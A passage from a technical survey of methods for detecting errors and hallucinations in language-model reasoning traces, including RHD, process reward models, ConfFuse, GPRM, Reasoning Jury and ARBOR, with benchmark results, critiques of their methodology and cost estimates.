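To validate the score, Sun's group sampled 300 GSM8K word problems and had GPT-4o add an irrelevant sentence to each. In an invented example, a baker makes 40 rolls and sells 25, and five of the rolls are slightly smaller than the rest. If a model subtracts the five smaller rolls, the extra sentence has misled it.

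GPT-4o then rated how much the extra sentence had misled each reasoning step. A step that mentioned the sentence only to dismiss it counted as not misled. The misled steps had an average reasoning score of 2.671, compared with 3.267 for the others.

The gap fits the idea that misled steps come from shallow pattern-matching, but it could also arise because the two groups contain different kinds of steps. A misled step is often a single operation on a number copied from the question, while the other steps may include planning and checking. A fairer comparison would match misled steps with correct ones of similar length and function. The test also depends heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote the irrelevant sentences, merged them into the questions and judged their effect.

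### Three patterns in hallucinated traces

Sun and colleagues next compared the truthful and hallucinated traces in ReTruthQA. They found that the reasoning score fluctuates more in the early steps of hallucinated traces. Their measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

CV = σ / μ

The early steps are the first half of the trace, rounded up. Suppose the first four steps of an eight-step trace score 1, 3, 1 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.5. If they score 2, 2.2, 1.8 and 2, the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is 0.14, so the CV is about 0.07. The CV averaged 0.239 for hallucinated traces and 0.150 for truthful ones.

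Step length can also affect this measure, because a step's score is an average over its tokens and averages over fewer tokens are noisier. If token scores varied independently, scores for four-token steps would have five times the standard deviation of scores for hundred-token steps. The group's splitting rule can turn a run of cue words into several tiny steps, so a trace with such runs may have a high CV just because some of its steps are short. Merging short steps before computing the CV would show how much of the difference remains.

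The next pattern is in attention, the weights that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. Sun and colleagues call an earlier step suspect if its reasoning score is in the lowest quarter or above 4. The share of late steps' attention that went to suspect steps averaged 0.382 in hallucinated traces and 0.307 in truthful ones. If they take the lowest quarter within each trace, about a quarter of the steps are suspect even in a trace with no errors, which would help explain why the truthful figure is so high.

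High attention to a bad step doesn't show that the model accepted it. In the train example from the first section, step 4 has to refer to the wrong duration in step 2 to correct it. Sun's measure would treat that correction the same as a step that built on the error.

The third pattern links the reasoning score to perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens it wrote. In a random sample of 200 steps, those with higher reasoning scores tended to have lower perplexity. But in hallucinated traces, steps whose scores jumped above 4 averaged a perplexity of 1.872, compared with 1.499 for steps from stable stretches of truthful traces. Sun and colleagues call this spurious verification, in which the model rechecks its work and makes it worse. RHD therefore treats a positive correlation between score and perplexity as a warning sign.

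The evidence is weaker for this explanation than for the difference itself. GPT-4o labeled the step before such a jump correct much more often than the step after it, which Sun and colleagues interpret as verification introducing errors into correct reasoning. But these traces all end in a wrong answer, so later steps would tend to be wrong more often than earlier ones even without a jump. Steps from hallucinated traces without a jump would be a better control.

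The group also argues that inconsistency between early steps triggers the rechecking. But the group asked GPT-4o whether a step "introduces a new solution approach", and a model can change its approach without contradicting itself.

### One score for the trace

RHD adds up four terms:

H = α₁ · average score + α₂ · CV + α₃ · attention share + α₄ · correlation

A higher H means the trace is more likely to be hallucinated. To set the four weights, Sun and colleagues tried all 14,641 combinations of values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, they chose 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4.

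If its correlation is −0.2, a trace with the hallucinated group's average CV and attention share has a total of 0.9 × 0.239 + 0.8 × 0.382 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.44. A trace with the truthful group's averages and a correlation of −0.5 would have a total of 0.18.

The best weights differ widely between settings. These are the ones for deciding whether a single trace is hallucinated:

| Model and domain | Average score | CV | Attention share | Correlation |
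|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 7B, science | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 7B, multi-hop | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 14B, mathematics | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 14B, science | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 14B, multi-hop | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Early fluctuation has zero weight in half of the settings. For the 7B model on multi-hop questions, the attention share is the only term left, with a weight of 0.3, so RHD gives the same ranking as the attention share alone. A builder who moves RHD to a new model or kind of question will therefore probably need labelled traces to set the weights again.

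The sign of the average-score term is hard to reconcile with the theory. If low scores mark shallow steps, the term's weight should be negative, but the weights can't be negative. A higher average can therefore only make a trace look more hallucinated, which makes sense only if overthinking raises the average more than shallow steps lower it.

The sign also conflicts with GRPO-R, a training method from the same paper that rewards steps for a higher reasoning score, up to a cap. The grid search usually set the weight to zero, which avoids the problem, but set it to the maximum in the last row of the table. Since very low and very high scores are both supposed to be bad, it would be more natural to use the share of steps below a low threshold and the share above a high one.

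The results for GRPO-R provide little evidence about what the score measures. On the diamond subset of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.414 after GRPO-R and 0.359 after the standard version of the training. On the extended set, which contains the diamond questions, it scored 0.357 after GRPO-R and 0.359 after the standard version.

Sun and colleagues also removed one term at a time in a test that ranks several traces for the same question. For the 7B model, dropping the CV hurt most in science, and dropping the attention share hurt most on multi-hop questions. In another check, changing the layers that supply the attention had no effect in mathematics or science because the attention term had a weight of zero in both.

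The total score does not show where the error is. For example, early scores of 1, 3, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 3, 1 have the same CV, although the shallow steps are in different places. The suspect steps used to compute the attention term might show a reader where to start looking, but Sun's group did not test this.

RHD needs only one pass over the finished trace and no extra samples. The main practical difficulty is memory. The 7B model has 28 attention heads per layer, so the full attention weights for a 10,000-token trace take up about 5.6 GB per layer at 16-bit precision. The code should sum the attention between steps as it runs instead of storing every weight.

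### Results on ReTruthQA

The table compares the AUROCs of RHD and other detectors on traces from the 7B model. SelfCheckGPT samples several responses and checks whether they agree, and EigenScore measures how much the hidden states of several responses differ. P(True) is the probability the model gives to its own answer being true. UQAC uses attention to find the tokens that matter most to the answer, then estimates confidence from them.

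| Detector | Type | Mathematics | Science | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHD | Layers and attention | 0.798 | 0.653 or 0.719 | 0.736 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Several samples | 0.773 | 0.682 | 0.689 |
| EigenScore | Several samples, hidden states | 0.754 | 0.649 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | Critic model | 0.751 | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| P(True) | Token probability | 0.722 | 0.621 | 0.540 |
| Perplexity | Token probability | 0.703 | 0.543 | 0.643 |
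| Qwen2.5-32B | Critic model | 0.694 | 0.653 | 0.642 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Token probability | 0.690 | 0.555 | 0.612 |
| UQAC | Token probability and attention | 0.667 | 0.630 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 0.660 | 0.615 | 0.569 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 0.556 | 0.569 | 0.542 |
| Trace length | Length | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.582 |

Sun and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives RHD a result of 0.653 in science, below GPT-4o's 0.705. A summary of the ICLR 2026 version on the website Paper Notes gives RHD 0.719, which puts it ahead, but lists the same science results as before for GPT-4o, EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT. The summary gives no reason for the change. Until someone reruns the comparison, it is unclear whether RHD beats GPT-4o in science.

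RHD's mathematics figure is the same in both versions, but the strongest competitor in the summary is SelfCheckGPT, at 0.773, rather than EigenScore. With so few mathematics traces, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.80 is about 0.04. RHD leads EigenScore by 0.044, GPT-4o by 0.047 and SelfCheckGPT by 0.025. The detectors score the same traces, so some of the error cancels when comparing them, but calculating how much requires each detector's score on each trace.

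According to the same summary, most of RHD's results are statistically significant. Sun and colleagues repeated their randomised experiments three times. A test that compares only repeated runs, unlike one that resamples whole questions, would not account for the small number of questions.

RHD also had some advantages in this comparison. The group found the patterns in ReTruthQA and then tested the detector on it. The group chose the weights by two-fold validation. This usually produces one set of weights for each half of the data, but the paper lists only one set for each setting. If the group picked the weights that scored best across both halves, the reported AUROC is too high. A test on a new dataset with the weights fixed in advance would avoid both problems.

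For the 14B model, the preprint reports that RHD scores 0.729 in mathematics, 0.765 in science and 0.726 on multi-hop questions. The process reward model trained on PRM800K scores 0.727 in science, fairly close to RHD and far above its own 0.571 in mathematics. That is surprising for a model trained only on mathematical solutions, and suggests that the ranking of detectors depends heavily on which traces a small dataset contains. ReTruthQA also leaves out many of the errors that GPT-4o-Mini noticed, as the labelling section explains, which puts detectors that read the text at a disadvantage.

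Length is a weak detector for single traces, but it does better at ranking several traces for the same question. On MC1, a ranking measure, length scored 0.579 in science for the 7B model, compared with 0.621 for RHD and 0.250 for GPT-4o. Length may be more informative in ranking because all the traces answer the same question, so question difficulty doesn't vary.

The ranking figures are hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues define MC1 as the share of questions in which the highest-scoring hallucinated trace scores above every truthful one, and MC3 as the share of hallucinated traces that score above every truthful one. Averaged over questions, MC1 can't be lower than MC3, yet RHD has an MC1 of 0.369 and an MC3 of 0.464 for the 14B model in mathematics. The code must compute at least one of them differently, so the AUROCs are safer to compare.

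### Later work on attention between steps

Like RHD, *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) uses attention, but it measures how much the final answer attends to each step. It treats steps that receive little attention as noise and finds that some are irrelevant while others repeat earlier reasoning. To test which repeated steps matter, it groups similar steps and keeps either the earliest or the latest from each group. A linear probe on the resulting answer embedding detects hallucinations better with the latest steps than with the earliest.

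This finding is relevant to RHD's early-fluctuation term, which uses only the first half of the trace. If a model works through the same point several times, the last version may be a better indicator of whether the answer is right. The two results are still compatible, since one concerns the content of repeated steps and the other concerns fluctuation early in the trace.

RFS-Guard, presented at ACL 2026, compares the attention between steps with their similarity in hidden space. RHD's attention term depends only on the reasoning score of the earlier step, so it does not account for whether the two steps concern the same thing. A similarity measure could help distinguish a late step that returns to an earlier point from one that draws on unrelated material.

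Similarity alone would probably not distinguish a correction from a repeated mistake. In the train example, the step that corrects "3 hours 25 minutes" to "3 hours 35 minutes" has the same subject and almost all the same words as the step it corrects. Tests of this kind of detector should include pairs in which the later step repeats an error and pairs in which it corrects one, and should report the false alarm rate on the corrections separately.

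## Verifiers that read the text of each step

A verifier that reads text takes the question and the trace, and returns a score for each step or a list of the steps it marks as wrong. The best such verifiers find most errors in short mathematical solutions but do much worse on long traces. On DeltaBench, the main benchmark of long traces, even strong models from 2026 miss more than a third of the bad sections and wrongly flag about four in ten of the good ones.

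### How a process reward model scores a step

A process reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. The builder replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a small classifier. The input is the question followed by the steps, with a separator token after each step. The classifier's output at each separator is the score for the step before it, so one pass over the text gives every score. In a model that reads from left to right, each score depends only on the text up to that separator.

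Training compares the scores with step labels. If yᵢ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and rᵢ is the score, the loss for a solution is

L = −Σ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

A wrong step that scores 0.2 adds 0.22 to the loss, and one that scores 0.9 adds 2.30, so training penalizes confident mistakes most.

The source of the training labels strongly affects a verifier's performance. In a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a model trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had large-scale step supervision, had the best overall result. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes how to train a verifier without step labels by distilling a language model's ability to evaluate solutions. The trained verifier beat the language model used directly as a judge by 8 F1 points on GSM8K and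 14 on OlympiadBench.

### Typed errors in FG-PRM

A single correctness score does not show what kind of error a step contains. In 2024 Li and colleagues trained six process reward models, one for each error type in their taxonomy, and called the set FG-PRM. They had few labelled examples of each type, so they generated their own. A language model first checked whether a correct step could contain a given type of error, since a purely arithmetic step, for example, has no real-world fact to falsify. Llama-3-70B then wrote a faulty version of the step, guided by instructions and two examples. This expanded small samples of GSM8K and MATH to 12,000 examples each.

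On synthetic test data, FG-PRM beat GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku at finding steps that contained calculation errors or conflicted with the user's information, the user's instructions or earlier steps. The two prompted models did better on false facts and fabrications, probably because they are larger and contain more factual knowledge. On human-labelled solutions, FG-PRM scored an F1 of 0.526 for detecting conflicts with the user's information, compared with 0.394 for an ordinary process reward model.

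The typed labels also helped to pick the best of 64 candidate solutions. With Longformer as the base model, FG-PRM chose a correct solution for 94% of GSM8K problems and 57% of MATH problems. A single model trained on the same injected errors, but without their types, reached 89% and 54%. Part of the gain may come from using six models instead of one.

Injected errors are cleaner than real ones because Llama-3-70B generated each one on request after a correct history, so the training data contain few examples of a model revising its earlier reasoning. The mix of error types also varies by model. He et al. found that calculation errors made up 17.9% of the errors in traces from QwQ-32B-Preview but only 3.1% in those from DeepSeek-R1, so a good arithmetic checker would help far more with QwQ-32B-Preview.

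### From step scores to a verdict

A list of scores still has to be turned into a decision about the trace. In an invented example, the question asks for the total cost of carpeting a 6 m by 4 m room at £20 a square metre.

1. The cost is the area times the price per square metre. (0.95)
2. The area is 6 × 4. (0.90)
3. That is 28 square metres. (0.20)
4. Wait, 6 × 4 is 24, so the area is 24 square metres. (0.85)
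5. The carpet costs 24 × 20, or £480. (0.90)

The numbers in brackets are scores from a process reward model. The table shows the results of applying different rules to these scores, with a threshold of 0.5. The last two rows use ConfFuse, explained below, with a score of 0.9 for the whole trace.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | Reject |
| Product | 0.13 | Reject |
| First score below the threshold | Step 3 | Error at step 3 |
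| ConfFuse, weight 0.6 | 0.62 | Accept |
| ConfFuse, weight 0.75 | 0.725 | Accept |

The third rule correctly locates the first error, which is the task in ProcessBench. The minimum and the product reject the trace even though its conclusion is correct, because neither accounts for the repair in step 4.

Taking the minimum or the product of the step scores also penalizes longer traces. Li's group adds the logarithms of the scores, which is equivalent to taking their product, and argues that this avoids penalizing length because correct steps score close to 1. But fifty correct steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.36. With the minimum, if each correct step has an independent 1% chance of scoring below the threshold, about 6% of sound traces with six steps are wrongly rejected, and 79% of those with 154.

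Another rule uses the change in score from one step to the next. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) considers this rule among others. In the carpet trace, it would flag step 3, where the score falls by 0.70. For each model, the paper picks the rule and threshold that work best on ProcessBench's GSM8K subset, following the procedure of Zheng and colleagues. The GSM8K score is therefore not a held-out result, and the threshold applied to olympiad problems is one fitted to school problems.

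ConfFuse, which Zhang and colleagues presented at AAAI 2026, combines the lowest step score with a judgement of the whole trace:

f = λ · g + (1 − λ) · min(s₁, …, sₙ)

Here g is the global score, the s values are the step scores and λ is the weight on the global score. In the carpet example, with λ = 0.6, f = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. In the experiments, λ was 0.75 and a trace was accepted if f was at least 0.5.

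Suppose instead that the model never repairs the error. Step 4 multiplies 28 by 20 to get £560, and step 5 gives £560 as the answer. Both steps follow correctly from the wrong area, so a model that judges each step locally might still score them 0.85 and 0.90. The step scores are then the same as before, so the fused score depends on whether the global model detects the error. If the global score is still 0.9, ConfFuse accepts the wrong answer, while the minimum would have rejected it. At λ = 0.6, ConfFuse rejects the trace only if the global score falls below 0.70.

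With the fusion, a low step score therefore no longer rejects a trace by itself. At the published weight, a trace with a global score of two thirds or more passes even if one of its steps scores zero. A builder who worries more about missed errors than false alarms should lower the global score's weight, or send any trace with a very low minimum step score to a second check. The fused score also doesn't show where an error is, so anyone who needs to find it has to keep the step scores.

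### ConfFuse's data and gains

The global model in ConfFuse is a Qwen3 model with 1.7 or 8 billion parameters, trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour one output over another. Seven reasoning models wrote traces for GSM8K and MathQA problems. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred assessment of each trace with access to the reference solution, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one without it. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if the two assessments differed on whether the trace was hallucinated, which left 55,425 pairs. The step scores come from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

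These are F1 scores for whole traces. ASDiv and SVAMP are sets of word problems that played no part in training.

| Detector | GSM8K and MathQA | ASDiv | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.769 | 0.802 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.805 | 0.836 | 0.876 |
| Global model, 8B | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.886 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as critic | 0.854 | 0.868 | 0.883 |
| ConfFuse, 8B | 0.859 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

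Most of ConfFuse's lead over the process reward model comes from its global model. Adding the minimum step score improves the result by another 0.027 on the first dataset, 0.016 on ASDiv and 0.011 on SVAMP. Fusion gains almost nothing when the untrained Qwen3-8B replaces the global model. ConfFuse roughly matches DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model.

These gains are less certain than they look. GPT-4o labeled the traces, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. Human review covered 10% of the training pairs, and its kappa of 0.84 measures how well two annotators agreed with each other. The group chose λ = 0.75 by comparing results on the same datasets that appear in the table. The problems are also at school level, where long detours are less common than in olympiad mathematics.

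### Critics and verifiers that reason first

A critic model needs no special training. In ProcessBench, it receives the question and the numbered steps, and must examine each step and return the index of the earliest wrong one. In DeltaBench, it must identify every faulty section. Unlike a verifier that outputs only a score, a prompted critic can explain its verdict, but it may also report an error that isn't there or return an index that doesn't match its explanation.

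Several newer process reward models combine the two approaches. R-PRM, GenPRM and ThinkPRM, all from 2025, write an analysis of the step before they judge it. ConfFuse tested the value of such an analysis by having its global model give only a score. The small model's F1 on GSM8K and MathQA fell from 0.769 to 0.590. The larger model's F1 fell from 0.832 to 0.795 on the same datasets and from 0.855 to 0.719 on ASDiv. Some of the drop may be due to the change in output format, since the models had been trained to write an explanation with every score.

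Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, extend this design by showing the verifier the rest of the trace. For each step it receives the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the step itself and all the later steps. It then answers four questions:

- Does the step agree with what came before?
- Do later steps use it sensibly?
- Is it valid in itself?
- Does it still serve the problem?

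Finally, the verifier writes a verdict of correct or incorrect, which becomes part of the input for the next step. The group trained the verifier on correct solutions with injected errors, then improved it with reinforcement learning on hard examples from PRM800K.

The verifier misplaced the first error less often when it could see later steps. Without them, it located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, put it in the wrong place in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. With them, it put the error in the wrong place in 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this difference to exploratory steps that look wrong until later reasoning builds on them. Showing the verifier its earlier verdicts helped on balance, although one mistaken verdict can mislead its judgement of every later step. The share of cases in which it found the first error but then judged later steps inconsistently fell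 from 45.1% to 35.5%.

### Results on ProcessBench

The table lists verifiers from ProcessBench's release in December 2024 and later ones, using figures that the GPRM group collected. The scores are F1 percentages, using ProcessBench's own definition of F1.

| Verifier | Type | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Process reward model | 24.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 22.9 | 42.1 |
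| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 50.7 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Critic | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 51.4 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic, reasoning model | 57.8 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic, reasoning model | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| R-PRM-7B (2025) | Reasons, then scores | 63.8 | 70.4 |
| GenPRM-7B (2025) | Reasons, then scores | 71.8 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-4B (2026) | Reasons, then scores | 71.5 | 74.3 |
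| GPRM-14B (2026) | Reasons, then scores | 73.9 | 75.8 |

At release, most process reward models did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Zheng's group got better results by simply fine-tuning a Qwen model on PRM800K's human labels, which suggests that the other models' automatic labels accounted for much of their poor performance.

A verifier can have a low F1 because it misses errors or because it flags correct steps. On OlympiadBench, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 94.1% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 31.0% of the faulty ones. Skywork's model raised false alarms on most of the correct solutions, accepting just 31.9%, and still located only 17.9% of the errors. A higher threshold for flagging steps might help Skywork's model but would make Llama-3.3-70B worse.

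GPRM's lead is smaller than its abstract suggests. The reported gain of 5.4 points on ProcessBench compares the 14-billion-parameter version with R-PRM. That version beats GenPRM, which has half as many parameters, by 1.5 points, and the 4-billion-parameter version only ties with GenPRM. All of these models score well below o1-mini, a critic from 2024. But they are small enough for users to run cheaply themselves, which isn't possible with o1-mini because OpenAI never released its weights.

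ProcessBench is now a poor test of the strongest critics. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang et al., August 2026) leaves it out because its solutions are much shorter than the traces in newer benchmarks. The paper adds that ProcessBench's problems have been public for years, so models may have seen the solutions in training. Two newer benchmarks use fresher problems. *LSR-Ben* (2026) has the same task as ProcessBench, finding the first error, in nine areas of logic and science. *Hard2Verify* uses recent olympiad problems with solutions written by frontier models. It tested 29 critics and process reward models, and the strongest process reward models scored between 35 and 60 on balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps flagged and the share of correct steps not flagged.

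### Why long traces are harder

Wang's group also measured the length of the texts in these benchmarks. ProcessBench solutions average from 264 tokens for GSM8K to 759 for OlympiadBench, and Hard2Verify solutions average 2,008. The 1,920 traces that the group sampled from nemotron-3-super, a 2026 reasoning model, on the AIME 2026 problems were much longer, averaging 13,025 tokens and about 154 steps each. FG-PRM's Longformer can read at most 4,096 tokens, fewer than the average DeltaBench trace contains.

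The steps also differ in how they are divided. Before annotation, Zheng's group removed all line breaks from the ProcessBench solutions and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones, so that each step would be a complete piece of reasoning. Raw traces are not edited this way, so one step may be just "Hmm" while another works through three cases. A verifier trained on cleanly divided steps has seen few examples of either. Errors in ProcessBench also cluster in the first few steps, so a verifier can score better by favoring early positions, which may not work on a trace with 154 steps.

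Verifiers make a different kind of mistake when a model abandons an attempt. *ARBOR*, by Li and colleagues, gives an example in which Qwen3-8B solves a logic puzzle by splitting it into two cases. At step 90, Qwen3-8B contradicts the assumption that defines the first case. The verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, misses this and instead flags step 112, where Qwen3-8B correctly gives up that case. To catch the error at step 90, a verifier has to check the step against an assumption made 24 steps earlier. A verifier that expects every step to carry the argument forward can also mistake a retraction, such as step 112, for an error.

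Training data rarely show a model recovering from an error, because the labels often stop at the first error or mark everything after it as wrong. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses the second convention to evaluate its scores on ProcessBench, but acknowledges that this convention may not reflect how real reasoning proceeds. A verifier trained on such labels may learn to keep its scores low after an error, even when the model has corrected the error.

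Thresholds do not transfer well between datasets either. He et al. expected cut-offs tuned on other datasets to be unreliable for DeltaBench, so they flagged sections that scored more than one standard deviation below the dataset average. This avoids choosing a threshold by hand, but it nearly fixes the number of flags in advance. If the scores are normally distributed, the rule flags about 16% of sections however common errors are. It also requires scores from a large set of traces before it can be applied to a single trace.

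With this rule, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found 30.3% of the bad sections in DeltaBench with 35.0% precision. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each trace, was 29.2%. GPT-4-turbo-128k, the best critic when the benchmark was released in February 2025, reached 40.8%. Reasoning models had no advantage as critics, and o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other reasoning models, so a model's review of its own traces is a poor substitute for an outside critic.

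### Reasoning Jury

One critic often misses errors that another finds. Reasoning Jury, the system from Wang's group at Amazon that numbers a trace's steps, therefore uses several models as jurors. Each juror works alone at first and lists the defects it finds. For each defect, it names the steps at fault, explains what went wrong, quotes the trace as evidence and rates the severity. The prompt tells jurors to drop any criticism that could apply unchanged to a different problem.

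The system then combines the lists in one of two ways. In consolidation, a model receives the trace and all the lists, checks the findings and merges them. In deliberation, the jurors argue in turn under a moderator that sees the discussion but not the problem or the trace. The moderator chooses who speaks next, tracks unresolved disagreements and ends the debate when no juror raises a new argument. It then writes the final list, keeping defects that a majority supported or no juror disputed.

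The table compares a jury of three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with single critics. Costs are per Hard2Verify solution, at July 2026 list prices.

| System | Hard2Verify, balanced F1 | DeltaBench, balanced F1 | DeltaBench, macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 55.7 | 39.7 | not reported |
| Jury, all findings pooled | 80.2 | 61.7 | 48.2 | not reported |
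| Jury, consolidation | 80.3 | not reported | not reported | $0.033 |
| Jury, deliberation | 82.3 | 61.5 | 47.9 | $0.062 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 58.4 | 43.4 | $0.396 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 61.8 | 47.2 | not reported |

Most of the gain comes from having three independent readings. Pooling every step that any juror flagged, without discussion, raises balanced F1 on Hard2Verify from 69.3 to 80.2. A majority vote scores only 67.4 because jurors seldom cite exactly the same step for the same problem. Deliberation adds about two points to the pooled score on Hard2Verify and nothing on DeltaBench, so someone who needs only the error locations can skip it. Without deliberation, the jury also uses less compute than consolidation. Deliberation is more useful when a person has to read the result, because it removes duplicates and contradictions, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the explanations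 are accurate.

The paper's abstract describes the jury as better than frontier models and names Opus, Sonnet and Gemini. But GPT-5.4 alone beats the jury of gpt-oss models on Hard2Verify, and with the benchmark's own shorter prompt it scored 85.3, higher than every jury in the paper. The margins of error are about three points either way, so the results suggest that the cheap jury comes close to the best single critic.

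All these systems are far from reliable on the long traces in DeltaBench. The reported recall and balanced accuracy imply that the jury flagged 64% of the bad sections and about 40% of the good ones. On Hard2Verify, it flagged 79% of the wrong steps and about 14% of the correct ones. Part of the difference comes from mismatched rules. The jury is prompted to flag every step that builds on an earlier error, while DeltaBench sections are judged separately. DeltaBench's evaluator also counts useless sections as positives along with wrong ones, so when the jury rightly doesn't flag a correct digression, that counts as a miss.

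The scoring protocol affects the results almost as much as the detector does. The jury's F1, pooled over all traces, is 45.2 under DeltaBench's rules, which discard flags after the last annotated section, and 26.6 when every section is counted. Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 10 of the longest traces, even after several attempts, and the comparison excludes those traces.

In a trial on the AIME 2026 traces, which came from current reasoning models, a jury of four open-weight models found at least one defect in 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers and in 505 of the 1,536 with right ones. Some of those 505 contain real flaws that did not affect the final answer, but nobody checked how many. When Nemotron retried the flagged problems, it answered 76.2% correctly with feedback that included the explanations and severities, and 71.2% with feedback that gave only the step numbers. The explanations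 therefore contained useful information, although some may have stated the correct value outright.

### ARBOR

The verifiers above rely on a language model to work out what each step depends on. ARBOR, published in October 2026, records those dependencies explicitly. The language model Qwen3.8-27B classifies each step as one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, making an assumption, checking a result or rejecting a branch. It also rewrites the step's content in a fixed format, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" are recorded as the same fact. An ordinary program then adds the step to a tree, in which each node holds an intermediate result and everything established on the way to it.

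The tree allows errors to be defined as relations between steps. A derivation is unsupported if the facts on its own branch and the rules of the task don't permit it. The same statement may be sound on one branch and unsupported on another, which is how ARBOR catches step 90 in the logic puzzle. Leaving a branch counts as a failure only if that branch could still have led to a solution. The program also detects repeated work and false verdicts, where the model checks a result incorrectly.

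Li's group tested this on logic puzzles, the 24 Game (combining four numbers to make 24) and planning problems, using traces from Qwen3-8B. Four expert annotators reviewed the steps that each method flagged as unsupported deductions:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
| Token confidence | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 9% | 9% |

A method's recall here is the share of confirmed errors it flagged, out of all those flagged by at least one method. This excludes errors that every method missed, so true recall is probably lower.

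The gap is large, but the process reward model was at a disadvantage. It was trained on mathematics but tested on puzzles and plans. Li's group also set the model's threshold so that it flagged as much text as ARBOR did, whether or not its scores justified that many flags. ARBOR also has information that a general verifier lacks. Its program contains the rules of each task, and it uses the puzzle's unique solution or a planner to decide whether a branch can still succeed. A fairer comparison would use a strong critic model with the rules and the solution in its prompt.

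ARBOR works only on tasks with checkable answers and a finite set of possibilities, which rules out mathematical proofs and open questions. The parser was at least 89% accurate on every task, but it was tested only on traces from Qwen3 models and would need to be checked on each new model family. For tasks with explicit rules, such as scheduling or configuration, tracking the state in code is worth considering before training a verifier.

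On every task, Qwen3-8B's own checks caught fewer than a third of its unsupported derivations. Annotators similarly found many useless reflections in DeltaBench.

### Cost per trace

If the builder runs the reasoning model, a probe adds very little computation, because generation has already produced the hidden states. Even ReProbe, the small transformer probe described earlier, has under 10 million parameters. A process reward model with 7 billion parameters needs only one pass over the trace, but it does at least 700 times as much arithmetic per token as ReProbe. A probe loses this advantage when a separate open model has to read the trace to supply the hidden states.

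Verifiers that write an analysis need more compute, and for some of them compute grows faster than the length of the trace. GPRM rereads the full trace for every step. This adds up to about 7,000 tokens for a ProcessBench solution of 759 tokens and nine steps, and about 2 million for a trace the size of nemotron's, unless the software can reuse earlier computation. ARBOR makes one model call per step, or about 154 for such a trace, but each call covers only the step, its neighbourhood and a summary of the facts so far.

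Reasoning Jury with deliberation used about 159,000 tokens per Hard2Verify solution, compared with 21,000 for a single reading by Opus 4.6, but it was still cheaper because gpt-oss-120b costs much less per token. At those prices, checking a million solutions of that length would cost about $396,000 with Opus, $62,000 with deliberation and $33,000 with consolidation. Running a probe or a process reward model on every trace and sending only the suspicious ones to a critic can reduce the cost. The critic can correct false alarms, but errors that the first detector misses never reach it, so the detector's threshold for flagging a trace has to be low.

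## Catching an error while the trace is still being written

If a detector flags an error while the model is still writing, a developer can stop the trace before later steps build on that error. The detector can use only the question and the steps written so far. This excludes the student network of Alvarez and Baheri, which needs the finished trace, and any rule that uses the trace's total length. Lu and colleagues report the most detailed results for reasoning traces. Their probes rank steps well, but at the usual threshold they miss about two thirds of the hallucinated steps early in a trace. The published results also don't show how often the probes would interrupt a correct trace.

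### Recall, delay and false alarms

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) defines an alarm as the first time a running statistic passes a threshold:

τ = min{t : Wₜ > b}

Here Wₜ is any number computed from the scores up to step t, and b is the threshold. Let θ be the position of the first error. An alarm at or after θ is a detection, with a delay of τ − θ steps. An alarm before θ is false, and so is any alarm in a trace without errors. If a trace contains an error but ends without an alarm, the detector has missed the error.

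Evaluating an early detector requires three figures: the share of faulty traces in which it detects the error (recall), its average delay, and the share of traces in which it raises a false alarm. Any one of these can be misleading on its own. For example, a detector that catches two errors in ten, each within one step, has a short average delay only because the average leaves out the eight errors it missed.

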